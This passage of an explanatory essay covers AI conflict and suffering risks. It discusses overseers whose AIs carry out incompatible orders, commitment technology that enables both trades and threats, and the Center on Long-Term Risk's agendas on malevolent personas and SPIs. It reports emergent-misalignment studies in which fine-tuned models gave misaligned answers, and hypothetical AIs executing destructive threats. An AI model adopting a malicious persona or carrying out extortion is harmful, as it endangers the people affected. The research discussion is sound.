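The simplest problem is that overseers can want incompatible things. Suppose Alice tells her AI to press the button unless Bob pays, and Bob tells his AI never to pay. If both AIs obey, Bob's AI refuses and Alice's AI presses the button, which destroys all of Bob's money. Neither AI has malfunctioned, and testing each one's alignment separately would reveal nothing wrong.

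Even if the overseers are more careful, an AI might have to decide before it can consult them, which could easily happen in a commitment race. The 2022 series also considers AIs that lack the abilities needed to cooperate, or that misunderstand the relevant preferences. For example, an overseer who says "never give in to blackmail" may be thinking of demands for money in exchange for silence. An AI trying to obey might also apply the rule when someone threatens to create millions of suffering minds, and the overseer might be horrified by the result.

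Reducing conflict may not require intent alignment. A paperclip maximiser would lose paperclips in a war, so it has a reason to settle disputes less destructively even though it doesn't care about people. Training that doesn't reward spite would also make an AI less dangerous in a conflict, even if it weren't otherwise aligned.

All this gives researchers work to do beyond ordinary alignment, but it doesn't show that they should do it now. Overseers with a capable, obedient AI could ask it how to avoid conflicts, and it might well give better advice than today's researchers can. As with Christiano's argument about urgency, this works if good advice arrives before anyone makes an irreversible commitment. Intent alignment would make the advice trustworthy, but it wouldn't guarantee that the overseers asked for it or followed it.

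### Contracts that also enable threats

Better commitment technology could make the future much better by making trade easier. In MacAskill's example, environmentalists keep the Earth's ecosystems and utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible, settle distant galaxies. Both groups could get most of what they want, as long as each can trust the other to honor the deal for a very long time.

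The same technology would let a group make a binding commitment to produce whatever another group hates unless it receives more resources. Clifton argues that this greater credibility could make threats more common.

A trade requires both parties' consent, while one party can make a threat alone. A system that enforced only commitments signed by everyone they affect could therefore support MacAskill's deal without helping an extortionist. However, an extortionist might be able to bind itself by other means, such as building a machine that carries out the threat automatically. The restriction would also prevent a target from using the system to promise never to give in.

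DiGiovanni wants cooperative forms of commitment to develop faster than others, which seems more realistic than stopping commitment technology altogether. But governments would find it hard to write this distinction into law. Forethought notes that existing laws against extortion and blackmail don't rule out every threat that could destroy a great deal of value, and takes this as a sign that an objective distinction may be very hard to make.

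### How the Center's priorities have changed

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research gives some indication of what suffering-focused researchers consider worth doing. According to its *Transparency* page, the Center began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that ceased operations in 2025. Its 2019 research agenda, which the Center now dates to 2020, covered AI strategy and governance, credible commitments, peaceful bargaining, experiments with existing kinds of AI, human overseers and the theory of rational choice. The Center also supported work on malevolence and on concern for digital minds.

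The Center on Long-Term Risk published a list of priority areas in August 2020. It now calls the list outdated, although several of the areas still matter to its plans. The 2022 series then addressed the narrower question of when technical work on conflict would achieve something that general progress in AI and alignment wouldn't.

By the time of its annual review in December 2025, the Center had settled on two agendas. One studies how language models acquire undesirable characters, or "personas", and the other aims to get AIs to use SPIs. Jesse Clifton had stepped down as executive director in January that year, and one of his two successors left in August.

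The personas agenda grew out of research on emergent misalignment. In one study, models trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 50% of the time. In another, GPT-4.1 trained only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers malicious personas especially worrying from an s-risk perspective.

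This partly departs from the original argument about threats, in which an indifferent agent creates suffering only as a bargaining tactic. A malicious agent might create suffering without demanding anything. The SPI agenda is closer to the original argument.

In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes narrowing its focus further, from personas in general to malevolent ones. It had published its SPI agenda in April, after a workshop in February, but a shortage of researchers held back progress. Six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas and only one on SPIs. The Center planned a four-week online course on SPIs for August to find more people.

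These choices are only weak evidence about probabilities, because a research group also has to consider what its staff can do, what funders will support and whether a problem is tractable. Experiments on personas can produce results within months, and other AI safety researchers have taken them up, while theoretical work on SPIs needs rarer skills. The Center has since listed plans for its SPI work in 2027, but says it wouldn't be surprised if expert feedback changed them.

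Some researchers who work on conflict have also questioned how well anyone can estimate effects on the distant future. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 paper by Sylvester Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, develops the idea that when people can't assign probabilities to distant consequences without being arbitrary, they should set those consequences aside and decide based on the rest. The paper argues that this favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the long-term future. Work on threats could still be justified under this approach if its effects were predictable enough, and the Center says it looks for interventions that seem beneficial even after allowing for deep uncertainty.
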